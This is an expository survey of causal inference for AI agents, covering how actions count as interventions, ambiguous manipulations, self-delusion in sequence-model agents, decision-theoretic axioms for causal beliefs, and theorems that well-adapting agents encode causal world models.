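Validity is stronger than emulation, which requires only that some intervention in the model reproduce the result of each action. If every action changes the distribution, a complete graph can always emulate the system, because we can take each variable's new conditional probabilities from the results and use them as its new mechanism. Finding such interventions after the fact is therefore no evidence that the graph's arrows are right.

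### The circular reading

In a model, an intervention replaces some mechanisms, keeps the others and adds no dependence that the graph rules out. It seems natural to recognise interventions in the world by the same features. On this reading, an action counts as a given intervention if the probabilities it produces meet three conditions:

- Each variable that the intervention targets has the intended new mechanism.
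- Every other variable has the same probabilities given its parents as the model assigned it before.
- The distribution satisfies the Markov condition for the model's graph.

If an action meets all three conditions, then by the Markov condition the distribution it produces is a product with one factor per variable. The factors for the targets are the new mechanisms, and the rest are the model's old ones. This product is what the model predicts for the intervention. Conversely, any action that produces the predicted distribution meets the three conditions. An action therefore counts as the intervention precisely when the model's prediction is correct, so every model that fits the observations is valid and no action can refute it.

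Suppose an agent believes barometer → pressure → storm. Its model gives a 79.4% chance of low pressure after a fall in the barometer, but when the agent pushes the needle down, the pressure is low on only 30% of days. On the circular reading, the push changed the probability of low pressure given the barometer, so it was a joint intervention on the barometer and the pressure, which set the chance of low pressure to 0.3 regardless of the needle. For that joint intervention, the model gives a storm probability of 0.31, which is what the agent observes. However often the agent pushed the needle, it would find no evidence against its model.

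### The impossibility result

One might hope to find a better reading by listing what a good one should do. Jørgensen and colleagues take it for granted that an action must at least give the targeted variables their intended mechanisms. They then consider four further requirements:

- **D1.** If an action produces the distribution that the model gives for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
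- **D2.** An action never counts as two interventions for which the model predicts different distributions.
- **D3.** Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- **D4.** An action that creates dependences the graph rules out counts as no intervention.

Each sounds reasonable, but together they lead back to the circular reading for every action that changes the distribution.

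An action counts as an intervention d if and only if the model's prediction for d is correct. D1 ensures that the action counts whenever the prediction is correct. For the converse, suppose an action counts as d. By D4, the distribution it produces satisfies the Markov condition for the graph, so some intervention b in the model reproduces it, namely the one that replaces every mechanism with the conditional probabilities found under the action. If we add b to the list of interventions under consideration, the action counts as b by D1 and still counts as d by D3. By D2 the model must then predict the same distribution for b and d, so its prediction for d is the distribution the action produced.

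At least one requirement must be dropped. Dropping only D4 achieves little, since complete graphs rule out no dependences and models that use them would remain irrefutable. Jørgensen and colleagues construct a reading that violates only D3, solely to show that one exists, but they do not expect it to be useful. They take dropping D1 or D2 more seriously.

### Two readings that allow refutation

The perfect-intervention reading drops D1 and counts actions only as perfect interventions. An intervention is perfect if each target's new mechanism does not depend on the target's parents, as when a coin toss sets the needle's position. A variable with parents is a target if it has become independent of them, and a variable without parents is a target if its distribution has changed. The other variables need not have kept their exact mechanisms, so the model can be wrong about them.

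The single-variable reading drops D2 but, like the other reading, keeps D4. An action counts as an intervention on a variable if that variable has the new mechanism and its old one no longer fits, whatever else has changed. An action that changed two variables therefore counts as an intervention on each and on both together, and the model may give three different predictions for it.

Applying these definitions to the weather shows how much they differ:

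| Model | Action | Perfect-intervention reading | Single-variable reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| barometer → pressure → storm | Push the needle down | Survives | Refuted |
| barometer → pressure → storm | Make the pressure low on 60% of days | Refuted | Refuted |
| barometer ← pressure → storm | Push the needle down and make a storm certain | Survives | Refuted |
| barometer ← pressure → storm | Push the needle down and seed clouds | Refuted | Refuted |

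On the perfect-intervention reading, pushing the needle again does not refute the mistaken model, because the pressure no longer depends on the needle and so looks like a second target. Changing how often the pressure is low does refute the model. The barometer then falls on 58% of days, and because it still varies with the pressure, the action counts as an intervention on the barometer alone. For that intervention, the model predicts low pressure on 48% of days, but the true figure is 60%.

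The last two rows concern the true model. Suppose that seeding clouds raises the probability of a storm from 0.8 to 0.9 at low pressure and from 0.1 to 0.2 otherwise. Storms still depend on the pressure, so the perfect-intervention reading treats the action only as a push of the needle. The model then predicts storms on 31% of days, but they occur on 41%. Under the single-variable reading, any action that changes two mechanisms at once refutes the model, apart from some degenerate cases, even if the model is correct about both mechanisms.

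Jørgensen and colleagues also construct a case in which this reading supports the wrong causal direction. One binary variable influences another, but every available action changes both, in proportions that exactly match those produced by an intervention on one variable in the reversed graph. The reversed model is therefore valid and the original is not. Such a coincidence is unlikely in practice, but it shows that a model can be valid under a reading and still have the wrong arrows.

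An experimenter would probably give up D1 and write down in advance that clamping the needle counts as do(B = falls), regardless of the results. The definition of an interpretation allows a list of which actions count as which interventions, and with such a list the agent could no longer use its excuse for the failed prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that successful science often works this way, with protocols, background knowledge and conventions restricting which actions count. But the list rests on further causal beliefs, such as that fingers do not alter air pressure, so when a prediction fails, the list may be at fault. Jørgensen and colleagues especially doubt that people can rely on a shared, unspoken understanding when a language model proposes the experiments, a human carries them out, and the language model judges the results.

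Another possible reading counts only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention. If volunteers who agree to smoke for a week also start exercising to compensate, their health afterwards is poor evidence of the effect of smoking alone. This reading would exclude their behaviour because the exercise is an unnecessary extra change. But simplicity is hard to define. In one example, a person can stand at any of six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Of the left-hand positions, the nearest brings a penalty and the other two bring a reward. A model built from someone who chooses at random predicts a reward two-thirds of the time after going left. That is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick any left-hand position at random, but wrong if it is to take the fewest steps, which always leads to the penalty.

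### Ambiguous manipulations

The left-hand side of the room is a single value of a variable that one can bring about in several ways. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give a medical example. Researchers find that high total cholesterol goes with heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. Unknown to them, total cholesterol combines two kinds: LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Spirtes and Scheines use invented probabilities, with high HDL in 20% of people and high LDL, independently, in 40%:

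| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Among people whose total cholesterol is medium without any treatment, 61% have heart disease. If someone sets the total to medium, the probability is 10% if they do it with high HDL and 80% if they do it with high LDL. The overall rate is 48%, so the same instruction could greatly reduce heart disease or greatly increase it. The probability of heart disease under do(total = medium) therefore has no definite value until someone specifies how they will set the total.

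A randomised trial would not expose the problem. If every patient in the treatment group took the same drug, the trial would produce one figure, perhaps 0.1, and the data would not show that another drug could produce 0.8. Spirtes and Scheines consider that figure misleading on its own. They would rather report both possible effects, average them using prior probabilities for the underlying variables, or answer "can't tell".

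The ambiguity of a manipulation does not always matter. In a second version of the example, the probability of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, and is 0.3 when the total is medium. Every way of bringing the total to medium therefore has the same effect on heart disease, but the effects on other variables may differ. HDL in this example also causes another disease, which affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of the rest, so the risk of that disease depends heavily on the method used.

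Researchers can also learn less from observation when they allow for ambiguous manipulations. Spirtes and Scheines compare what one can reliably conclude from the same data with and without this ambiguity. If every manipulation is unambiguous, the data in the original example imply that changing total cholesterol has no effect on the HDL-related disease. If manipulations may be ambiguous, the correct answer is "can't tell", because raising total cholesterol through HDL would make the disease much more common.

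Jørgensen and colleagues use a version with continuous quantities to show how the circular reading would hide a model's failure. In their version, one extra unit of LDL raises a heart disease score by 2, and one extra unit of HDL lowers it by 1. A model with a single arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease, fitted to observations, predicts an increase of 0.5 for each unit of the total. Raising LDL by one unit raises the score by 2 instead, which refutes the model on either of the non-circular readings. On the circular reading, that action doesn't count as an intervention on the total alone, because an action counts only if the score responds as predicted, as it does when LDL and HDL each rise by half a unit. They prove that on the single-variable reading no causal model of just these two variables is valid for the interventions they consider, so reversing the arrow doesn't help.

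### Starting from actions

Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, instead defines actions first and then asks which of them count as interventions. An action is a function that maps each state of the system to another state, such as the change a robot makes by running a particular routine. A process that nobody interferes with, also a function, then maps the resulting state to an outcome. Cohen divides the outcome into variables only after defining the actions and the process.

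The main example is a robot arm that arranges dominoes. The process consists of pushing one of them and waiting until everything has stopped falling. Suppose that in some arrangement, domino 7 falls whenever domino 3 does. Cohen calls a relation of this kind a mechanism if it holds whatever the starting state and continues to hold after many further actions. This one fails as soon as the robot removes domino 5, so it is not a mechanism. The relation between the neighbours 3 and 4 is more durable, because it survives the removal of dominoes elsewhere and most changes in which domino the robot pushes.

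An action is a surgical intervention if it replaces exactly one mechanism with a new one that is similarly durable. Placing a barrier between dominoes 3 and 4 is surgical because it changes what happens to domino 4 and leaves the other neighbouring pairs as they were. Pushing the row from the opposite end is not, because it reverses many arrows at once. Cohen argues that one graph therefore cannot easily describe even a table of dominoes, although the theory can represent any ordinary structural causal model as a special case.

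The theory also defines when an agent's simplified model is accurate, or "veridical". Carrying out an action in the world and then describing the result in the model's terms must always give the same result as describing the starting state in those terms and then applying the model's version of the action. A matching condition applies to the process. Like the experimenter's list, this definition pairs each of the agent's routines with one operation in its model beforehand. An agent that believed barometer → pressure → storm could not reclassify a push of the needle after seeing the weather. Even if it decided that the push was not surgical, its prediction would still be wrong.

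Defining actions on the detailed state removes the ambiguity about cholesterol, because two diets that both lead to a medium total are different functions. Cohen accepts that this is impractical for most scientific work, where nobody can describe the detailed state. It is also unclear which imaginary actions the theory should admit. For example, people can reason about what would happen to the tides without the moon, though they have no routine for removing it.

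### Recorded actions and chosen actions

A robot with a list of its own routines still has to learn what they do, often from recordings of somebody else. The simplest approach is to estimate P(next state | state, action) from the recordings and use it as if it were P(next state | state, do(action)). To see when this works, let h stand for anything that the state leaves out. The two probabilities are averages of the same quantities with different weights:

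P(next | state, action) = Σₕ P(next | state, action, h) × P(h | state, action)

P(next | state, do(action)) = Σₕ P(next | state, action, h) × P(h | state)

They agree if the recorded action carries no information about h once the state is known, for example because someone randomised the action, or if h makes no difference to what happens next. Kori and Russo add two technical requirements, positivity and consistency. Positivity means that the action sometimes occurs in the state in question, since otherwise there is nothing to average. Consistency means that a recorded action has the same result as it would have had if someone had set it. An action that comes in several versions with different effects, like a change in total cholesterol, can violate consistency.

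The driver who brakes for hazards outside the camera's view shows how much the two probabilities can differ. Suppose that there is such a hazard on 10% of occasions, and that the driver brakes on 90% of those and 5% of the others. With a hazard, the probability of a collision is 0.2 if the car brakes and 0.8 if it does not. Without one, there are no collisions.

| Probability of a collision | Car brakes | Car does not brake |
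|---|---|---|
| Estimated from recordings of the driver | 0.133 | 0.009 |
| When a machine that cannot see the hazard sets the action | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Braking cuts the risk of a collision by three-quarters, but in the recordings collisions are about 14 times as common after braking as after not braking, because two-thirds of the occasions on which the driver braked involved a hazard. If the camera had shown the hazards, a model that took them into account would have estimated the probability of a collision when there was a hazard as 0.2 with braking and 0.8 without, whoever chose the action.

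### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

The error can compound when a system both predicts and acts. A sequence model learns to predict the next item in a series from the earlier ones. It can be turned into an agent by training it on records of an expert and then carrying out the actions it predicts. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations* that such an agent can come to treat its own actions as evidence about the world, which they call self-delusion.

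In their smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the right one. A model trained on the expert's choices and their results, but not the prize's location, learns that each box is chosen half the time and that a prize always follows, which is correct for the expert. But an agent that picks a box at random and then conditions on its choice concludes that whichever box it picked must contain the prize, because the expert would not have opened it otherwise. The true probability is one half.

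The remedy is to treat past actions as interventions and past observations as evidence. If θ is the hidden fact, a is the action and o is the observation that follows, the two ways of updating are:

conditioning on the action: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have acted this way. When the agent acted without knowing θ, that factor does not belong in the calculation. The agent can still learn from the effects of its action.

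A longer example shows the effect of keeping the factor. An agent repeatedly chooses one of five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert, who knows which is best, chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. At the start, each machine has a probability of 0.2 of being the best. One play of a machine changes that machine's probability as follows:

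| | After a payout | After no payout |
|---|---|---|
| The agent conditions on its choice | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| The agent treats its choice as an intervention | 0.43 | 0.08 |

An agent that conditions on its choice of machine becomes more confident in that machine even when it pays nothing, because the choice multiplies the odds in the machine's favour by six and the failure only divides them by three. Each further play, successful or not, at least doubles the odds of that machine against any other, so the agent becomes more likely to choose it again. Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times for 20 rounds. Two of the conditioning agents settled mostly on a bad machine, while all three intervening agents were mostly choosing the best one by the end.

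The same can happen in conversation. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant's chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. A customer corrects it, but the chatbot later repeats the claim. A language model trains mostly on texts by people who had reasons for what they wrote. If the model treats its own earlier sentence as another such text, it takes the sentence as evidence that there are cheeseburgers. The customer's words should count as observations and the chatbot's own words as interventions.

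The network has to learn this distinction in training, because a network that has learned only to condition has no separate way to handle interventions. Ordinary training is enough for observations. The model predicts what comes next and is penalised according to what actually came. For actions, Ortega and colleagues propose "counterfactual teaching". The agent predicts the expert's action, then draws its own action from that prediction and carries it out. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what they would have done, and the penalty depends on the probability the agent gave to the expert's action. The agent's own action is the one that stays in the history. Because that action came from the agent's prediction and not from knowledge of the hidden fact, the agent learns that its past actions are not evidence about that fact.

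The method needs an expert who can respond to situations the agent creates, so recordings of an expert are not a substitute. If the agent opens box 1 and the recorded expert opened box 2, the recording does not show what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with box 1 may come from a game in which the prize was somewhere else. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem and argued that it requires assumptions about the hidden causes.

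An action can still be informative when it is an intervention. If a host placed the prize in whichever box the agent chose, the choice would determine the prize's location, and the agent would be right to expect the prize in that box. The joint probabilities are the same whether the prize's location is fixed before the choice or after it, so someone has to know the order from another source.

Conditioning on the action is often harmless. Reinforcement learning usually avoids the problem because its models treat the action as set from outside, as in Dawid's regime indicators, and do not assign it a probability. Conditioning and intervening also give the same result when the observations reveal the hidden fact. If the agent could hear the frog croaking in one of the boxes, it would know where the prize was before it chose, and it would learn nothing more from its own choice.

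## Testing an agent by its choices

An observer can learn about an agent's causal beliefs by watching what it chooses. For example, agents that disagree about what pushing a barometer's needle would do will sometimes bet differently on the weather. Economists have inferred ordinary beliefs from choices since Leonard Savage's work in the 1950s. Someone who would rather stake a dollar on rain than on a fair coin landing heads presumably gives rain a probability above one half. A person's preferences between bets determine all of that person's probabilities if those preferences satisfy certain axioms.

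### Bets after an intervention

Schenone (2018), in *Causality*, extends Savage's method to interventions. The decision maker first chooses which variables to set, and to what values, and then bets on the others. In one example, the bet is that a Mr Kane earns more than $100,000 a year. Someone might take this bet after learning that he chose to get a college degree, but refuse it if they had forced him to get one. The bets made under each choice of settings determine a separate probability distribution for that choice.

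In this framework, X causes Y if setting X changes how the decision maker bets on Y while they hold every other variable fixed. Drawing an arrow for each such pair gives a graph. Three axioms connect the graph to the bets:

- **Axiom 1.** Every group of variables contains at least one that no member of the group causes. This rules out cycles.
- **Axiom 2.** When betting on a variable, the decision maker would pay something to learn those of its causes that they do not yet know.
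- **Axiom 3.** If neither of two variables causes the other, a decision maker who knows the causes of both would pay nothing to learn one of them before betting on the other.

Schenone also assumes that the decision maker maximises expected utility after every intervention, gives every combination of values a positive probability, and has left out no common cause. The axioms then hold exactly when a unique DAG represents the preferences, with its arrows pointing from cause to effect and its missing arrows matching the independences in the decision maker's beliefs.

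Axiom 3 applies after any intervention, so it covers the altered distributions as well as the observational one. The first three axioms therefore require each distribution to factorise over the graph without the arrows into any variables that were set, but they don't require the distributions to share mechanisms. A decision maker could satisfy all three and still believe that low pressure brings a storm with probability 0.8 if nobody interferes, but 0.5 once anyone sets the pressure or the needle. Axiom 4 excludes this by requiring bets on a variable to depend only on the values of its causes, whether the decision maker observed those values or set them. Schenone proves that adding this axiom makes it possible to calculate causal effects from observed probabilities alone.

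Axiom 3 is worded too strongly in the 2020 version of the paper. It lets the decision maker also know any other variables, including a common effect of the two variables in question, and knowing a common effect usually makes its causes dependent. Someone who understood the earlier university admissions example would therefore violate the axiom. Limiting the extra variables to ones that neither of the two influences would fix this.

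Schenone offers the axioms as rules for a well-built statistical model and treats whether people obey them as a separate question. To use the axioms as a test, an experimenter would have to collect bets after every possible intervention.

### Preferences between interventions

Agents often care about what an intervention does, not about side bets on its outcome. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, therefore start from preferences between interventions, including conditional ones such as "if the interest rate is 5%, borrow a million dollars". In their deterministic models, background factors that nobody can set determine every other variable through a system of equations. The agent is uncertain only about the background factors.

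Their main device is a test for indifference. Suppose that, on a given stormy day, an agent is indifferent between pushing the needle up and pushing the needle up while also making a storm happen. Halpern and Piermont interpret this as a belief that the storm would happen anyway with the needle up. They state most of their axioms in terms of such indifferences:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
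| Cancellation | If two lists of actions amount to the same thing in every situation, the agent cannot favour the first list in one comparison without favouring the second in another. |
| Model uniqueness | For each state of the background, the agent treats at most one combination of the other variables as possible. |
| Definiteness | After any intervention, every other variable has some value. |
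| Centeredness | Setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else. |
| Recursivity | No chain of influence leads back to its start. |

Preferences satisfy all five exactly when they maximise expected utility under some acyclic system of equations, with some probabilities for the background factors and some utilities for outcomes. The equations need not be unique. An agent that did not care about storms would be indifferent to adding one, so an observer could not learn from its choices what it thinks causes storms. Halpern and Piermont show that the model is unique if and only if the preferences also satisfy a stronger version of definiteness, under which exactly one value passes the indifference test.

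These axioms guarantee stability, because the resulting model is acyclic and deterministic, but not factorisation, because no axiom makes the background factors independent of one another. Suppose an agent has no concept of air pressure. It believes that one background factor moves the barometer, another brings storms, and the two are correlated. It can satisfy all five axioms with a model that has no arrow between the barometer and the storm, although its beliefs make them dependent. This agent could be right about the weather records, the effect of pushing the needle and the effect of forcing a storm, but no DAG with mechanisms over the barometer and the storm alone can get all three right.

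Representation theorems like these recover an agent's beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) add that one might be able to assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random. To connect an agent's choices to the real causal structure, one has to consider how well the agent performs.

### From good performance to a causal model

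In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must know to keep performing well when its environment changes. Their agent makes a single decision, perhaps after observing some variables, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. The environment is a causal Bayesian network that includes every common cause. The agent is told what has changed in the environment and must then choose well without further practice.

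The changes are local interventions, which pass a variable's value through a fixed function. A constant function gives a hard intervention. Other functions could reverse a barometer's dial or shift an object two metres to the left. Because the function depends only on the variable's own value, a local intervention makes sense whatever the graph is. Making the pressure respond to the barometer would create a cycle if the barometer already responded to the pressure, so specifying that change would require assuming part of the graph that the test is meant to recover. Richens and Everitt also allow mixtures, in which one local intervention is chosen at random.

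The argument relies on two assumptions about the task. First, the agent's decision does not influence any variable that in turn affects its utility. Betting on a storm satisfies this, but seeding clouds to cause one does not. Second, the best policy depends on the environment's probabilities. Otherwise, an agent could follow one fixed policy everywhere without needing to know anything about its surroundings.

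Richens and Everitt prove three theorems:

- **Theorem 1.** If an agent chooses optimally under every mixture of local interventions, then for almost all environments its policies determine the graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences its utility, including those that do so only through what the agent observes.
- **Theorem 2.** If the agent's regret is never more than δ, its policies determine an approximate model. The errors in the model's probabilities are zero when δ is zero and grow in proportion to δ while δ is small.
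- **Theorem 3.** A causal model that includes all common causes is enough to find optimal policies for any utility over its variables and after any soft intervention. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the resulting regret grows in proportion to the error.

"Almost all" excludes environments with special coincidences. For example, a variable might change the spread of a payoff but not its average, so it never affects expected utility and an optimal agent can ignore it. An environment drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of containing such a coincidence.

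An observer who sees only the agent's decisions can therefore work out causal relations among variables that neither of them can see. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that passive records of those variables would almost never be enough. Richens and Everitt suggest a medical use. If doctors could cure two diseases but not detect them directly, researchers could cure one across a population and infer how the diseases are related from changes in a doctor's prescriptions of pain relief.

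The theorems also limit what training can achieve. A program that learns only from weather records cannot be sure to bet well after every local intervention, because no single way of betting is right for all three graphs that fit the records. It would also need experiments, data from the changed environment or further assumptions.

### Reading the barometer model from bets

The proof infers probabilities from the point at which an agent switches its choice. Suppose the agent bets on whether there will be a storm, without seeing the barometer or anything else, and receives 1 if right and 0 if wrong. An experimenter tells the agent that they will force the needle down with probability q and otherwise force a storm.

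If q is zero, a storm is certain and the agent bets on one. If q is 1, the agent faces only the forced needle, so an agent with the correct model gives a storm a probability of 0.31 and bets against it. For values in between, the probability of a storm is 0.31q + (1 − q), which equals one half when q is 0.725. The observer can vary q to find the value at which the agent switches bets, then use that value to calculate the probability the agent assigns to a storm when the needle is forced, 1 − 0.5/q = 0.31.

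An agent that believed barometer → pressure → storm would not switch its bet. It gives a storm probability of 0.656 after someone forces the needle, so it already bets on a storm when q is 1, and the chance of a forced storm only makes a storm more likely. The experimenter should instead combine forcing the needle with preventing a storm. This agent then switches at q = 0.762, and its belief can be recovered as 0.5/q = 0.656. When someone forces the needle down, the agent wins 31% of its bets when it could win 69%. This is a regret of 0.38, so Theorem 2 would give only very loose bounds for this agent.

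A few more bets recover the rest of the correct model. In the last two rows of this table, the agent sees that the needle has fallen before it bets:

| With probability q, the experimenter | Otherwise, the experimenter | Agent switches at q = | Belief this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| forces the needle down | forces a storm | 0.725 | Storm after forcing the needle: 0.31 |
| sets the pressure low | prevents a storm | 0.625 | Storm if pressure is low: 0.8 |
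| sets the pressure not low | forces a storm | 0.556 | Storm if pressure is not low: 0.1 |
| sets the pressure low and prevents a storm | forces a storm and pushes the needle down | 0.526 | Barometer falls if pressure is low: 0.9 |
| sets the pressure not low and prevents a storm | forces a storm and pushes the needle down | 0.909 | Barometer falls if pressure is not low: 0.1 |

The first three beliefs determine the one missing number, the probability p of low pressure. They require 0.31 = 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p), so p = 0.3.

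The arrows are found by comparing similar bets. Forcing the needle up instead of down leaves the agent's storm probability at 0.31, so in its model the needle does not affect the storm. Setting the pressure changes the storm probability from 0.1 to 0.8, so the model includes an effect of pressure on the storm. In general, the proof sets every variable but one and checks which of those settings affect the remaining variable.

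The agent has to see the needle in the last two bets because the needle affects nothing else the agent cares about. If the agent could never see the needle, its policy would contain no information about how the barometer works, and Theorem 1 would cover only the pressure and the storm.

### Agents that sometimes choose badly

An agent with a small regret may switch at the wrong point, but only where the two bets are almost equally good. If the regret in the first bet of the table can be up to 0.05, the switch lies between 0.688 and 0.761, so the observer's estimate of the storm probability lies between 0.27 and 0.34. With regret up to 0.1, the estimate lies between 0.23 and 0.37. Doubling the permitted regret roughly doubles the possible error, as expected from Theorem 2. The procedure in the proof adds an arrow only when the differences are too large to result from such errors, so it never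 adds a false arrow but can miss a real one with a weak effect.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden yes-or-no variables, an arrow between them in a random direction, and a decision with two options. The simulated agent chose at random whenever both options met the regret bound. Even when the bound was 30% of the original difference in expected utility between the options, the method found the right direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. This is encouraging, but the method was given the variables, how the agent's utility depended on them, and the fact that the agent's decision affected neither of them.

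### Decisions that change the environment

Most of a robot's actions violate the first assumption, since they are meant to change its surroundings. Richens and Everitt expected their theorems to extend to such decisions, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. Ceriscioli and Mohan published such an extension in 2025.

Richens and colleagues approach the problem differently, by changing the agent's goals instead of its environment. Their agent sees the full state of its surroundings, and its goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another. They measure its failure rate, δ, relative to the best possible agent. If it succeeds half as often as that agent, for example, δ is 0.5. They prove that the agent's policy determines the probability P of each next state, given the current state and action, with an error of at most

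√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent again chooses between two alternatives. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a simple version of the goals. The agent tries an action 100 times, and must commit in advance to succeeding either at most k times or more than k times. The office robot, whose moves to the next room succeed 90% of the time, should switch from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches about 90. Under the formula with n = 101, an optimal agent's choices would reveal this probability to within about 0.04. The choices of an agent that achieved its goals only half as often would still reveal it to within 0.06.

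The result requires long sequences. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for immediate goals, its policy need not reveal anything about these probabilities. They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length, the agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the formula useless. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

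This result covers less causal structure than the 2024 theorems. Suppose each day's state consists of the pressure, the barometer reading and whether there is a storm. All three Markov equivalent graphs give the same probabilities for tomorrow's state, so an agent could plan perfectly with any of them, and we could not tell from its policy which was right. If pushing the needle were one of its actions, we could at least use the policy to rule out barometer → pressure → storm. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

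Nayebi relaxes the requirements on the agent. It may choose partly at random, and only its average regret over a set of test goals has to be low. If the probability of a storm is 0.31, an agent that bets on a storm a tenth of the time wins 65.2% of its bets, about 5.5% less than the 69% it would win by always betting against one. Low average regret therefore limits how often an agent can take the wrong side when one side is much better. It does little to limit errors on nearly even bets, but those errors matter less to the estimate. The average error in the recovered probabilities is at most the sum of two terms, one that shrinks as the goals get longer and one proportional to the average regret.

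These probabilities describe the effects of actions only if choosing an action amounts to intervening on it. Nayebi states this assumption explicitly and adds any departure from it to the error. Even a perfect estimate of the probabilities would not, in general, determine counterfactuals. When the agent sees only part of its surroundings, an observer can no longer recover the transition probabilities, because different hidden processes can produce the same behaviour on all the tests. Nayebi proves that, to achieve low regret, such an agent must still remember enough of its past to make the predictions the tests depend on.

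### How much a single policy reveals

An agent with one fixed goal needs much less information. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates the exact amount for an environment with n states and m actions, assuming an observer who initially treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. Learning which deterministic policy is optimal gives the observer n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, for any reward function that isn't constant across states.

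The proof works by counting policies. An agent that picks one of m actions in each of n states has mⁿ possible policies. Swapping the effects of two actions in some state turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best, so every policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. Ties are so rare that they don't affect the calculation. Learning the optimal policy therefore rules out all but 1/mⁿ of the possible environments.

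For the office robot's 400 states, assuming five actions, this comes to about 929 bits. A full description of its environment contains 798,000 independent probabilities, so the policy provides about a thousandth of a bit for each. Similarly, an agent that bets against a storm on an ordinary day reveals only that it thinks the probability of a storm is below one half. The earlier theorems recover precise numbers because they use the agent's choices across many interventions or goals.

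### Whether the model is inside the agent

Richens and Everitt conclude that an agent that adapts well enough "must have learned" a causal model. Formally, they claim that the agent's policy is informationally equivalent to a causal model, so anyone who knew the policy could work out the answer to any question that can be answered from the causal model. This leaves open how the agent produces its choices.

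An agent could bet on storms without seeing anything by using a list of probabilities. Each of the three yes-or-no weather variables has four local interventions: leave it alone, reverse it, set it to "yes" or set it to "no". That makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, and the list gives the probability of a storm under each. If the agent was told about any mixture of these combinations, it could average the probabilities accordingly and always bet correctly. An observer could use its bets to reconstruct the arrow from pressure to storm and the probabilities that go with it, but the agent would have only the list, without a graph or separate mechanisms.

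Such lists soon become impractical. With ten variables, the list would have more than a million entries, and a causal model would be far more compact. A capable agent with limited memory therefore plausibly stores something like a model, but the theorems do not prove this. Richens and colleagues accept this limit for their own result, which they say establishes that the policy encodes a world model, but not whether the agent uses that model to plan or what the agent can be said to know.

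The older good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, has a similar but more serious problem. Richens and Everitt point out that it shows only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state. That function could be trivial, such as always doing the same thing, yet people often cite the theorem as proof that any good controller must contain a model of the system it controls. A constant policy could not satisfy the conditions of Richens and Everitt's own theorems.

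Another concern is that telling the agent about each intervention might seem to give it much of the causal knowledge it is supposed to have learned. Richens and Everitt reply that this information only makes the task easier. An agent that could do the task without the information could also do it with the information, by ignoring it, so any knowledge the easier task requires is also required by the harder one. The reply is correct, but it doesn't show that any agent could do the task without the information. For example, an agent that sees nothing must be told whether someone has forced or prevented a storm if it is to bet well in both cases. The agent must also interpret the description of the intervention as the experimenter intended, and it is often unclear which real actions count as which interventions.

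The theorems also do not specify when the agent must acquire the causal information, only that it must end up with a good policy in each changed environment. Suppose an agent knew nothing about barometers but watched the weather for several years after every intervention before placing its bet. It could satisfy the regret bound, and its bets would reveal the correct model, but it would have learned the causal information from the new observations. Richens and Everitt therefore apply their conclusion about agents to those that adapt without retraining.

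The most demanding condition is that the agent must do well under every mixture of local interventions on every variable, including variables nobody could manipulate in practice. Good performance on a few interventions shows much less. If an experimenter only ever forced the barometer needle, the agent's bets would fit storm → pressure → barometer as well as the true graph. Richens and Everitt list this condition as a limitation, and expect agents that cope with fewer interventions to still have some causal knowledge, though a less complete model.

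Richens and colleagues also describe a version of their theorem that recovers the agent's beliefs instead of the facts. It assumes that the agent has a model and that its choices are nearly optimal according to that model, even if they work badly in the real world. In the barometer example, the switch at 0.762 would then be evidence that the agent believes the needle controls the weather. This version is useful for finding an agent's mistakes, but it cannot show that the agent has a model, because it assumes one.

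Poor performance is weak evidence that an agent lacks a model. An agent might represent the weather correctly and still bet badly because it miscalculates expected utilities or plans carelessly. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underestimate what such an agent knows, and that looking at a network's internal activations might reveal knowledge that its choices do not.

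## Testing a model by changing its internal states

An agent's choices can reveal a causal model without showing how the agent stores it. If the agent is a neural network, researchers can also examine its internal states. A network computes its output in layers, and its state at each layer is a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can overwrite some of these numbers partway through a computation and see how the output changes. They call this an intervention, the same word they use for pushing a barometer's needle, but here they are changing the network's internal state rather than an object in the world.

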